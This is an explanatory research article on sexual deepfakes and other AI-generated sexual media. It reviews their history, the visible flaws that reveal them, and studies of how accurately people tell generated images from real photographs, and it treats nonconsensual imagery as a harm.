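# Why synthetic sexual media is usually not taken as genuine, and whether greater realism will change that

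## What synthetic sexual media is, and what a viewer might believe about it

Synthetic sexual media is sexual imagery, video or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence. Some of it shows people who do not exist. The rest shows identifiable real people, nearly always without their consent, and is known as sexual deepfakes, from "deep learning" (the family of AI methods used to make the first examples) and "fake". The material has circulated since late 2017 and has become far easier to make. Many people who come across it assume that the scene never took place. Whether they would still assume this if the images had no visible faults depends on why they assume it now.

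### The main kinds

Face swaps came first. Software trained on photographs of a person puts that person's face over the face of a performer in an existing pornographic video. The body, room and movement come from real footage, so a face swap involves two real people, though viewers will usually recognise only one of them.

A nudified image begins with an ordinary photograph of someone clothed. The software keeps the face and fills in a body guessed from pictures of other people. In a fully generated scene of a real person, a generator produces the whole picture or clip, and only the likeness comes from that person. Generators can also create invented people from patterns in their training images, without modeling them on anyone in particular. Synthetic sexual media can include sound as well. Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review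 of social-science research, list voice mimicry among the techniques.

Commercial services divide roughly by whether they need images of a real person. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for the research company Graphika, Patane treats nudifying services as a separate business from AI companion and adult entertainment services. Nudifying services work from pictures that customers upload, and now make video as well, while the others do not necessarily use anyone's image. In *The Present and Future of Adult Entertainment*, Lapointe, Dubé and colleagues (2025) studied AI pornography websites, which they describe as giving users quick access to large amounts of customizable material. Someone who orders a picture to their own description knows where it came from, but anyone else who sees it may wonder whether it is genuine or believe that it is.

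### From a Reddit forum to current generators

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the word "deepfake" to the username of a Reddit member who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, too late to contain the method. By mid-January 2018, members of such forums had already packaged the software in an easy-to-use form, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Samantha Cole, who wrote that piece and helped break the story in December 2017, remembered the first videos as startlingly believable.

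In June 2019 an application appeared that altered photographs of women to make them look nude. Its makers withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought more traffic than their servers could handle, but copies of the application kept circulating. Ajder and colleagues note that even the paid version put a small mark on each picture to show it was fake. Customers knew the pictures were fake, but people who received them later might not have known.

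The same researchers, who worked for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, also counted the deepfake videos they could find online in June and July 2019. They found 14,678, up from 7,964 the previous December. Ninety-six per cent were pornographic, and all of the pornographic videos whose subjects they analysed targeted women, nearly all of them actresses and musicians. This is probably in part because most of the tools then needed about 250 images of the person, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Celebrities had that many images, and most other people did not.

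The researchers counted every video on dedicated deepfake sites. On the large mainstream pornography sites, they searched for "deepfake" and counted the results, except on one site that had blocked the word, where they looked by hand. They found 13,254 videos on dedicated sites and 802 on mainstream ones. The search would have missed most face swaps uploaded to mainstream sites as genuine recordings, so the figures don't measure how many of those there were.

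Ajder told Fortune in October 2019 that most deepfake videos were not yet good enough to fool most people, but that they would improve. They have since improved, and nudifying services now work from snapshots a customer has of anyone. Patane found these services advertising on mainstream social networks between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Four beliefs that can come apart

Taking an image as genuine means believing that it records a real event involving the person shown. This can involve several separate beliefs: that a camera recorded what the image shows, that the person exists, that the event happened, and that the body in the picture is the person's own. Which of these beliefs are false depends on the kind of synthetic sexual media.

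| | Is it a photograph? | Does the person exist? | Did the event happen? | Is the body the person's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | No | No | No | There is nobody for it to belong to |
| Face swap | Partly: real footage, false face | Yes | Yes, but to the performer | No, it is the performer's |
| Nudified image | Partly: real photograph, false body | Yes | The occasion did; the nudity did not | No, it is a generated guess |
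| Fully generated scene of a real person | No | Yes | No | No |

404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes pictures in which someone takes a real photograph of a famous actress on a red carpet, uses AI to make her dress more revealing or change her figure, and posts the result on X. A viewer who takes such a picture as genuine is right that the actress exists, attended the event and was photographed there, but wrong about her body or what she wore. If a researcher asked this viewer whether the picture was real, the answer "yes" would be mostly correct but would miss the alteration that wrongs her.

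A viewer of an invented person can mistakenly believe that a camera recorded a real model, without any opinion about who she is or what she was doing. Viewers of ordinary commercial pornography correctly believe that the camera, the performers and their bodies are real, but they know that the story is acted.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025), the philosopher Claire Benn draws a distinction that helps with the question "is this really her?" A picture can be "of" someone by likeness, when people can identify her from it, or by material connection, when a photograph of her was used to make it. In a face swap, the performer has the material connection but may no longer be recognisable. The woman whose face covers the performer's has both, though the body is not hers. Benn argues that either connection is enough to require consent, so the wrong does not depend on what any viewer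 believes.

### The claim and three proposed causes

A common claim is that viewers do not usually take synthetic sexual media as genuine. A 404 Media journalist who first saw a deepfake in 2017 makes a stronger claim about the celebrity videos of those years, saying they could look convincing but "they never fooled us that what we were seeing was real". The reason given is that it is very unlikely that one of the biggest actors in the world would suddenly make hardcore pornography and that a random account would be the one to post it, so even a photorealistic picture of this is plainly fake.

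People usually don't take synthetic sexual media as genuine, though they have believed some of it. Their disbelief has three possible causes, which affect different beliefs. Visible flaws, such as wrong anatomy or flicker, count against the belief that the image is a photograph. The setting, which includes the site, the account, the caption and how plausible the scene is for the person shown, counts mainly against the belief that the event happened. It can do so before anyone has looked closely. The third possible cause is the habits people bring from fiction. A viewer who treats a picture as a prompt for make-believe, imagining a scene without believing in it, may never ask whether it is true.

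Better generators remove the flaws, but they don't directly change the setting and may not change the habits. People who make fakes can, however, choose more plausible scenes, and that is roughly what has happened on X. The altered red-carpet pictures and wholly generated gym selfies that circulate there show celebrities doing things that celebrities do. The 404 Media journalist, who spots AI images as part of the job, doubts being able to pick these out while scrolling. The plausible settings contribute to that difficulty at least as much as the better image quality does.

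### Why the claim is hard to measure

People who report never having been fooled by a fake cannot be sure of this, because they can report only the fakes they recognised and would remember any others as genuine photographs.

Suppose someone sees a hundred synthetic images and recognises sixty. Asked later about the AI images they have seen, they will think only of those sixty, none of which fooled them. If generators improve and the same person recognises only thirty in a hundred, they will report half as many AI images despite seeing just as many. People could well miss this many. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found that, in a test on difficult images, people told generated pictures from photographs with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

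The most detailed recent survey of teenagers has the same difficulty. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the research firm Burson surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 online in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the census. When asked "Have you ever seen sexual content that you believed was AI-generated?", 44% answered yes, 54% answered no, and the rest preferred not to say. This question can only measure what teenagers believed they had seen, though elsewhere the report describes the 44% simply as having seen AI-generated sexual content. The 54% must include teenagers who have seen none of it, and may include others who have seen some and took it for ordinary photographs or video. Many could have made that mistake, since 74% of the whole sample had seen online pornography of some kind.

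Asking teenagers whether they have "ever" seen a fake reduces the undercount, because recognising one is enough for a yes. If a teenager has an even chance of spotting each fake, independently of the others, the chance of missing every one is one in two after a single fake and about one in a thousand after ten. The undercount should therefore be mostly among teenagers who have seen few fakes, and in answers to any question about how often they see them.

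What a viewer believes also depends on whom the picture shows. Of the teenagers who had seen what they believed was AI-generated sexual content, 76% had seen fictional characters, 71% strangers and 64% celebrities, while 24% had seen themselves or people they knew. (Such content is child sexual abuse material if the person shown is under 18.) Viewers know that a game character was never in front of a camera without having to look for signs of fakery, and they can doubt a picture of a celebrity largely because the scene is improbable. Fakes of strangers could most easily go undetected, since the viewer knows nothing about the person that the picture could contradict.

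Seventy-nine per cent of these teenagers had come across the material by accident, most often in social media feeds or mixed in with other content on websites, where there may be nothing to show that it is synthetic. One girl of 15 said that she sees a lot of it on TikTok or Instagram and that "it confuses me on what is real and what is not". A count of people fooled and not fooled would leave out this kind of uncertainty.

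The Common Sense Media report gives no figure for how confident teenagers are that they can tell real from fake, but it does include related results. Among teenagers who had seen synthetic sexual media, 60% agreed that such material makes it harder to know what real sex or real bodies are like, and 70% agreed that it makes them trust online content less. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 27% said that a trusted adult had talked to them about identifying fake content.

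Surveys have measured how confident adults are that they can spot fakes, though none specifically for sexual images. Sippy, Enock and colleagues, in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), asked 1,403 people in the UK whether they thought they could spot a deepfake. Of these, 17.4% said yes, 16.5% said no, and 66.1% were not sure. In a 2026 survey across five countries by the security company Malwarebytes, 85% said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content, up from 66% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*, 2026). People who say this can hardly be sure that they have noticed every fake they have seen.

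Viewers may also make the opposite mistake and take a genuine photograph for AI, or hear about a fake in the news and later misremember having seen it. In the UK survey, 18.8% of respondents said they had personally encountered deepfake pornography, but Sippy and colleagues warn that such self-reports could be too high or too low. They had a partial check only for political deepfakes, not for pornography. They listed some invented deepfakes alongside ones that had circulated, and on average 3.5% of respondents recalled the invented ones and 9.1% the circulated ones. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes some of the false memories, but it doesn't account for fakes that people saw and believed were genuine.

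No published study appears to have directly measured how often people who come across synthetic sexual media believe it is genuine. Lazard and colleagues, who narrowed 3,148 articles down to 64 for analysis, describe scholarship on deepfakes as being in its infancy. They cite an earlier review's finding that little is known about sexual deepfakes beyond first estimates of their prevalence and some aspects of victims' experiences. Marini, Ansani and colleagues come close in *Real is the new sexy*, which examines how arousal is affected by perceived realness, meaning how far a viewer thinks an image is a photograph of a real person. But the study does not measure how common that belief is outside the laboratory.

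To measure directly what viewers believe, researchers would need images of known origin, seen where people normally see them. They would also need to ask what viewers had thought without first prompting them to think of AI, and to distinguish the four beliefs in the answers. This is awkward but possible when the people shown are invented. Studying sexual deepfakes this way would mean showing participants images that the people in them never agreed to, which would add to the harm being studied.

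## Visible flaws: what gives generated images away

Researchers use the term "artefacts" for visible flaws caused by the way software generated an image, such as a sixth finger or skin that shimmers between frames. Artefacts can explain disbelief only to the extent that ordinary viewers notice them, but nearly all the evidence comes from people whom researchers had asked to look for them.

### Why generators leave flaws

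Face-swap software has to fit one person's face onto another person's head in every frame, matching the angle and light of the original footage. Where the fit is poor, viewers see a soft edge along the jaw, a face that differs in colour or sharpness from the neck, or a flicker when the head turns. A nudified image has a similar join where the generated body meets the original photo.

A fully generated picture has no such join, and its flaws come from how the generator learned. Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until the result resembles training pictures that fit the request. The model has learned which shapes and colours usually lie next to each other, such as one finger beside another, but it has no finger count or skeleton to work from. Hands are especially hard because they overlap, bend and hold things, so they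 look different in almost every photograph.

In video, each frame also has to be consistent with the one before. A mole, a ring or the pattern on a sheet should stay the same while the body and the camera move. The paper *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) attributes many failures to generators associating statistical patterns without understanding physical dynamics. Objects in their videos can speed up, slow down or change direction for no reason.

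Generated images probably have overly smooth skin and lighting because a model reproduces what is typical and tends to lose details that vary from one picture to the next, such as pores, stray hairs and blemishes. Photographers had also retouched many of the pictures the model learned from.

### From bad hands to moving bodies

In the first years after 2017, when most sexual deepfakes were face swaps, the most common flaws appeared where the swapped face met the rest of the image. The text-to-image generators that reached the public in 2022 produced different flaws. Fake pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports that they contained distorted hands and faces, objects held in impossible ways, and shadows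 that didn't match whatever cast them.

A guide for the public, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), sorts such flaws into five kinds:

- anatomical, such as extra fingers or a neck that is too long
- stylistic, such as waxy skin or a picture that looks like a film still
- functional, such as a strap that melts into a jacket, or garbled lettering
- violations of physics, such as a reflection facing the wrong way
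- sociocultural, such as swimsuits at a funeral

The guide warns that some generated images have no flaw that a person can see.

By 2024 anatomy was no longer the most common problem in the better generated images. Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors made more than 3,000 images, kept the 450 most realistic, and annotated the 218 that people found hardest to identify as generated. Of these, 58.7% had a functional flaw, 51.4% an anatomical one and 39.0% a stylistic one. Generated still images have improved a good deal since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images of a person giving a talk in a university meeting room, made from the same request by four leading generators released between March 2022 and November 2025, and the later images are plainly more realistic.

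Generated video is further behind. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) pairs genuine close-up videos of people cutting food with generated ones. In one clip from OpenAI's Sora 2, a tomato keeps its shape after the knife has gone through it, and in another the knife enters the hand. Human annotators noticed such errors immediately, although these clips came from the easier part of the test. Two other detection papers describe flaws more relevant to bodies. *Skyra* (2025) lists people whose identity changes during a clip and bodies that suddenly grow, shrink or twist, while *VideoVeritas* (2026) lists surfaces that flicker or seem to crawl, sharpness that comes and goes, and cloth that moves unnaturally. *ArtiFix*, a November 2026 paper on repairing generated video, still checks for body parts that morph, melt or appear from nowhere.

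These lists show which flaws occur, but not how often viewers would notice them. *Physion-Eval* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It asked untrained people to watch generated videos for physically implausible events, and they reliably spotted many. In first-person footage, they did best where things bent, broke or mixed, because the shapes changed visibly, and worse with friction, heat and flowing liquids. If this carries over to sexual video, which mostly shows soft bodies in contact, errors there should be among the easier ones to see. Viewers found errors harder to catch in videos from one recent model, Kling 2.5.

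### What users of AI pornography say about its look

The largest study of what people say about openly AI-made pornography contains little about whether it looks real. In *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography*, Döring, Le and Miller (2025) coded 390 Reddit posts dating from 2016 onwards, which they collected in August 2024. Of these, 39.5% concerned sexual deepfakes. The content of the material came up in 60.8% of all posts. Half mentioned who or what it showed, 12.3% the body or face, 3.3% the background and 3.1% the pose or act. The coding scheme had no category for realism or flaws, so the study does not report how many users found the material convincing or complained that it looked wrong.

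A few of the example posts, which the researchers reworded to protect their writers, mention appearance. One person who had tried several tools in search of photorealistic pictures called the results "mostly disappointing". Another could easily produce some backgrounds, such as a poolside, but not others, such as a shopping mall. A critic of the material expected a flood of "perfect, doll-like women" with exaggerated proportions. So people complained both that the pictures didn't look like photographs and that the bodies in them were too perfect, but three examples from 2024 or earlier can't show how common either complaint was.

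Even a proper count would have been hard to interpret, because only 14 of the 390 posts described the poster's own use, while 115 came from people who made the material. Makers already know their pictures are generated, so when one is disappointed that a picture isn't photorealistic, the flaw has lowered its quality without changing what the maker believes about its origin.

### The cues people cite, and whether they help

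People looking for signs of AI in an image look mostly at the people in it. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 participants 52 generated pictures and asked them to click on whatever seemed artificial. Most clicks on human subjects landed on faces and hands, and when the person was famous, participants focused more on the face. Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors found a similar preference in comments left by visitors to their test website. By an automated count, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, though functional flaws were the most common kind in the harder pictures.

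The best evidence on whether a cue helps concerns portraits. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,667 adults who had each judged 20 portraits, half of them genuine photographs and half made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Afterwards the participants ticked the cues they had used. The most common was a painting-like or artificial look (68.6%), followed by skin or fabric texture (65.3%). A general feeling was ticked by 49.1%, and the eyes and other facial details by 42.8%. These figures are somewhat too high, because a fault in the form marked nearly every box for 202 people. Excluding those people lowers the first two figures to 64.2% and 60.5%.

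Kim and colleagues left those 202 out of a regression that adjusted for age, sex and type of device. Of the nine visual cues on the list, only texture was associated with better performance. People who ticked it were right about 3.8 percentage points more often, and their odds of a correct answer were 1.36 times as high. For the painting-like look, the most popular cue, the odds ratio was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.23, so it may have made no difference. People who ticked the eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse. This doesn't prove that looking at texture improves judgement, since people who are good at the task may be more likely to notice texture. Each participant also filled in one checklist for all 20 portraits, so the data can't link a cue to a particular answer.

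Nineteen AI models that can interpret images judged the same portraits and gave a reason for each answer. The most common reason, given in 49.4% of explanations, was that skin or surfaces were too smooth. Answers that gave this reason were right 24.4 percentage points more often than the models' average on generated portraits, but 77.6 points less often on genuine photographs. Models that answered "AI" tended to describe the face as too smooth whether or not it was. People may do the same, which is a reason to be cautious about any list of cues they report.

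Posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members argue over whether pictures and videos are genuine, suggest that people rely heavily on what they can see. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, used language models to sort 10,745 comments that gave a reason, and found that 70.5% cited something visible or audible. Of those, 25.6% mentioned rendering faults such as blurring or warping and 12.8% mentioned anatomy. These two shares are rough because the sorting was less accurate for those categories than for most others. Only 3.9% of all the comments traced the item to its source. However, the forum's rules discourage people from giving away the answer to a challenge, and members may look things up more often elsewhere.

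Commenters concluded that the item was AI in 66.3% of comments that mentioned anatomy, against 53.1% of all comments. These figures show what persuades people, but they don't measure accuracy. People who search for flaws also find them in real photographs. Elmas could check the forum's collective verdicts for 285 posts, and members had called 55 of 166 genuine items AI (33%) and missed 24 of 119 generated ones (20%). Over the year studied, the odds of a genuine post being called AI rose by about 16% a month.

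de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, found one reason for such mistakes. They showed 255 engineering students pairs of pictures of cars or buildings, one genuine and one generated. The students picked out the fake 91% of the time when it had a futuristic design and the genuine one was ordinary, but only 55% of the time when it was the other way round. They were treating an unusual subject as though it were a flaw. If viewers judge bodies in the same way, they will sometimes doubt genuine pornography because the performer looks too perfect, and accept a generated person who looks ordinary.

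Training can correct some of this. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts before and after a half-hour session in which an expert went through 50 generated images and 7 genuine ones. Accuracy rose by 9 points overall. Most of the gain came from genuine photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, although with so few analysts the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. The 4-point gain on generated images could easily be due to chance.

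The analysts improved most on portraits, by almost 40 points. The researchers suspect that the analysts had been relying on hands and body proportions, which a close-up portrait mostly leaves out, and learned to look for waxy textures and excessive detail instead. In the analysts' written comments, mentions of anatomy fell from 58.4% to 43.5% and mentions of style rose from 12.8% to 20.0%, which fits this explanation, though the statistical evidence for both changes is weak. The explanation also fits the portrait study's finding on texture. For faces, at least, skin texture seems to be a better guide than the features people usually check, but few viewers have had the half hour of expert training to learn this.

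### Obvious and subtle flaws

Some flaws, such as a hand with seven fingers, show at a glance that a picture is generated, as clearly as a caption would. Viewers notice other flaws only if they look for them. Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors give an example of each. When a generated picture showed three students with malformed fingers, 84% of answers were correct. For a picture of a tennis player with a lopsided racket and slack strings, 54% were correct, which is close to guessing.

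Their experiment also varied how long people could look. People did worse than guessing on 43% of the generated images when they had one second, and on 17% when they had 20 seconds. For one of these images, the share of people who recognised it as generated rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds. Extra time helped most with functional flaws. Accuracy on those rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic flaws. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and noticing them can depend on knowing how a racket or a guitar should look.

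How obvious a flaw is also depends on the viewer and the screen. A malformed ear that is easy to see on a monitor may be invisible on a phone. Many people will sense that something is off about glossy skin without being able to say what. But ordinary retouching produces a similar look, so a viewer used to heavily retouched commercial pornography may see nothing strange in it.

Obvious flaws are probably rarer in the images people see than in generators' full output, because whoever posts an image has usually chosen it from several. The images that Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors picked by hand were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the unselected images made from the same prompts.

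Generated images can still contain subtle flaws that people no longer notice. In the portrait study, the best AI model classified 92.8% of the images correctly, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties, the most accurate age group. Another model identified all 132 generated portraits but also mislabeled 22.7% of the genuine photographs as AI. The portraits therefore seem to have contained evidence of their origin that people missed. However, the models may have had an unfair advantage, because the genuine photographs and the test images had been online for months or years and could have been in their training data.

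### Why viewers of sexual material seldom search

In all these studies, viewers had been prompted to consider whether the picture was real, but people watching pornography seldom are. They usually watch for arousal, and a viewer who mistakes an invented person for a real one loses nothing and may never find out. They focus on the face and body, so they are unlikely to check the lettering on a poster or the legs of a chair. Those who come across the material in a social media feed, as many of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey did, may see it for only a second or two.

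None of the experiments used sexual images, so this is an inference from how people look at other pictures. If it is right, casual viewers don't find subtle flaws, so these explain very little of their disbelief. Flaws can make these viewers disbelieve a picture only if the flaws are obvious or the whole picture has a look that people have learned to associate with AI. If viewers disbelieve a still image that has neither, they must be relying on something else.

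The person shown and people who know her have much more reason to look for flaws, but they may also have better evidence than the picture. In one of the posts that Döring and colleagues reworded, a woman had discovered that her fiancé was making sexual images of women they both knew, including her sister. The evidence she described was a list of AI tools in his computer's search history.

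## How accurately people tell generated images from real ones

People who are looking for fakes still miss many of them. When researchers ask participants to sort generated images from genuine photographs, average scores range from just above the 50% expected from guessing to about 85%. These scores alone don't show how often people believe fakes, because doubting a genuine photograph also lowers the score. Someone who accepts nearly every fake can get the same score as someone who doubts almost half of the genuine photographs.

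### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists separate these two cases with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity is how well a viewer separates generated images from real ones, and response bias is a leaning towards one answer regardless of the image. To calculate them, researchers need the hit rate, which is the share of generated images that the viewer calls AI, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine photographs that the viewer calls AI. The standard formulas, which Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues applied to the intelligence analysts they trained, are:

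d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here d′ ("d prime") measures sensitivity and c measures bias. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A viewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of image apart, while one with a d′ of 2 and no bias gets about 84% of each kind right. The viewer leans towards "real" if c is above 0 and towards "AI" if it is below 0.

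Suppose that Anna and Ben each judge 100 generated images and 100 genuine photographs, and each gets 110 of the 200 right, or 55%. Anna labels 55 of the generated images and 45 of the photographs as AI, so her sensitivity (d′) is 0.13 − (−0.13), or about 0.25, and her bias (c) is 0. Ben labels only 12 of the generated images and 2 of the photographs as AI, so his d′ is −1.17 − (−2.05), or 0.88, and his c is about 1.6, a strong bias towards answering "real". Ben is much better at telling the two kinds of image apart, and would score about 67% without that bias. Yet he takes 88 of the generated images as genuine, while Anna takes only 45.

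Accuracy scores also depend on the mix of images in the test. If 55 out of 100 are genuine, someone who answers "real" every time will score 55%, even if they cannot tell genuine images from generated ones.

### Averages over many experiments

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time. Accuracy was 53.2% for images, 57.3% for video, 62.1% for audio and 52.0% for text. The interval around the overall average, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes 50%, so the review describes human performance as at chance level.

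Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, almost the same as in the other review, but they concluded that people do better than chance. The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Stockner and colleagues looked at only one kind of material, which probably made their average precise enough to distinguish a result six points above guessing from chance.

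People in both reviews seem to have leaned towards answering "real". Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on genuine faces than on fake ones, and *As good as chance* puts the likelihood of spotting a given deepfake at only 39%. If that figure and the 55.5% overall accuracy came from the same experiments, and half the items were genuine, people must have been right about roughly 72% of the genuine items. That would mean poor sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.3) as well as a bias towards answering "real" (a c of about 0.4). The two figures come from slightly different sets of experiments, so this is only a rough reconstruction.

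The average of about 55% also leaves out the wide variation in accuracy that Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found when they reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*. They did not calculate an average themselves, and they found that researchers had measured accuracy in ways that are hard to compare. People's accuracy depended on the quality of the fake, whether they knew the person shown, their cognitive ability and how habitually they thought analytically.

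These reviews are partly out of date. Somoray and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2023, and the searches for *As good as chance* ended in October 2024. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, but people have also seen far more of their output, so it isn't clear whether average accuracy would have risen or fallen.

### Why one test gives 54% and another 85%

More recent experiments have produced sharply different results. In the experiment behind the 54% result mentioned earlier, Pavão had 165 people sort sets of 20 pictures as real or AI. The real pictures came from a large collection of captioned web images and had captions beginning with "a man" or "a woman". Pavão used those captions as prompts for the generator Midjourney v7, ran each one several times and kept the most realistic results.

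Participants did far better in the portrait experiment first reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which Kim and colleagues later reanalysed. Between August 2025 and January 2026, participants were right 85.2% of the time, and half of them scored 90% or more. To make the fakes, Kim and Kim gave each generator a real portrait, told it to write a prompt that would recreate the picture, and then ran that prompt in the same generator.

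Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors got results between these two with their hand-picked images from 2024. The table compares the three tests, and its last column gives d′, calculated from the two percentages beside it.

| Generated images in the test | Right on genuine photographs | Right on generated images | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked Midjourney v7 pictures of men and women | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.2 |
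| Hand-picked pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | 74% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Portraits recreated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.1 |

Accuracy on genuine and generated images is similar within each test, so a bias towards one answer can't explain the gap. Pavão's participants resembled Anna rather than Ben, and could hardly tell the two kinds of picture apart. The middle result would be somewhat higher if Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors had not excluded 72 images that more than 90% of people got right. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time, which is also between the extremes.

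Older people did much worse on the portraits. In the reanalysis by Kim and colleagues, average accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties, 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. Bias stayed close to zero at every age, so older participants were no more trusting or suspicious than younger ones. Nearly four fifths of the sample were under 40, and with equal numbers in each age group, overall accuracy would have been about 79%.

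Age still can't explain the gap. Pavão doesn't report the participants' ages, but even a group entirely of people in their sixties should have scored about 66% if the two tests were equally hard. Pavão also recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, who probably knew more about AI than most people.

Before the test, Kim and Kim showed participants four practice portraits, including one from each generator, and told them whether they had answered correctly. Pavão describes no practice round, and people who played several times improved only slightly.

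Other experiments suggest that a little instruction can raise accuracy by around ten points. The intelligence analysts' nine-point gain came with a rise of 0.36 in d′ and no clear change in bias. But Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on genuine faces by 5, so some of the apparent gain came from greater suspicion. Four practice pictures are unlikely to help more than half an hour with an expert, so they probably don't explain all of the 31-point gap.

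The choice of images probably explains most of the difference in average accuracy between studies. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87% in Pavão's test, and from 32% to 99% on the generated images that Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors used. Researchers can therefore get very different averages from the same people by choosing different pictures, and Pavão deliberately chose hard ones.

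However, people still got about 75% right on the hand-picked images from 2024, so hand-picking alone doesn't bring accuracy down to 54%. Pavão used a newer version of Midjourney, and accuracy also depends on the generator. In the reanalysis, Kim and Kim's participants spotted 80.4% of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% of those from Imagen 3. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested 104 people on landscapes, buildings and interiors from five generators. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, those participants spotted substantially fewer images from the more advanced models.

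Response times support this explanation. People who judged the portraits on a phone took about three seconds over each generated one, while Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture and did much worse, so haste was evidently not the cause. The most likely reason is that the portraits shared a look that people recognised at once, and the Midjourney pictures did not. Showing both sets of pictures to the same people would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

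Ability also varies widely between individuals. Among people who judged at least ten images in the study by Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right, compared with the roughly 1% expected from guessing. Working with images for a living doesn't guarantee this skill. Before their training, the analysts scored 72% on pictures from the same collection, slightly below the public's score of about 75%.

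### Video

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, showed 200 people 60 videos each, drawn from collections that were half fake. One hundred of them watched YouTube clips, with fakes made using ten different techniques, and were right 74.3% of the time. The other hundred watched home recordings of people doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers made the fake versions by swapping the person's face with publicly available tools. This second group was right 78.4% of the time, although the AI detectors in the study did little better than guessing on the same kind of video.

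Individuals were confidently wrong in 19% of their judgements about the YouTube clips and 17% about the home recordings. Combining everyone's ratings for each video removed most of these errors and raised accuracy to about 90%. The combined ratings were still confidently wrong about 19 YouTube clips and 8 home recordings, and most of these were fakes that people had taken as real (14 of the YouTube clips and all 8 home recordings).

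The size of the face had the clearest effect. On the YouTube clips, accuracy rose from about 67% when the face was small in the frame to about 87% when it was large. On the home recordings, people did slightly worse when the face had an exaggerated expression. If these results carry over to face-swapped pornography, viewers will often find it harder to tell fake from real, because faces are smaller when the camera has to show whole bodies, and the expressions are rarely neutral.

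Participants in that study knew they were looking for deepfakes. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary viewing by asking about fakery only after people had watched. In September 2023 they showed each of 365 Americans one of four versions of a seven-minute educational video about viruses, then asked whether they thought it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes, 18% said no and 28% didn't know. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes, 47% said no and 39% didn't know.

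Fewer than one in five people who saw the fully synthetic version said it was unaltered, but the study used a single video, and its software produced a face only 256 pixels wide, which current tools easily surpass. The more lasting result may be that many people who watched a genuine recording answered "don't know" once asked whether it was genuine. A forced choice between "real" and "AI" would have recorded their uncertainty as a belief they did not hold.

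Neither experiment tested whole scenes made by a current video generator, so both are better evidence about face swaps, where most of what the viewer sees is ordinary footage, than about fully generated clips.

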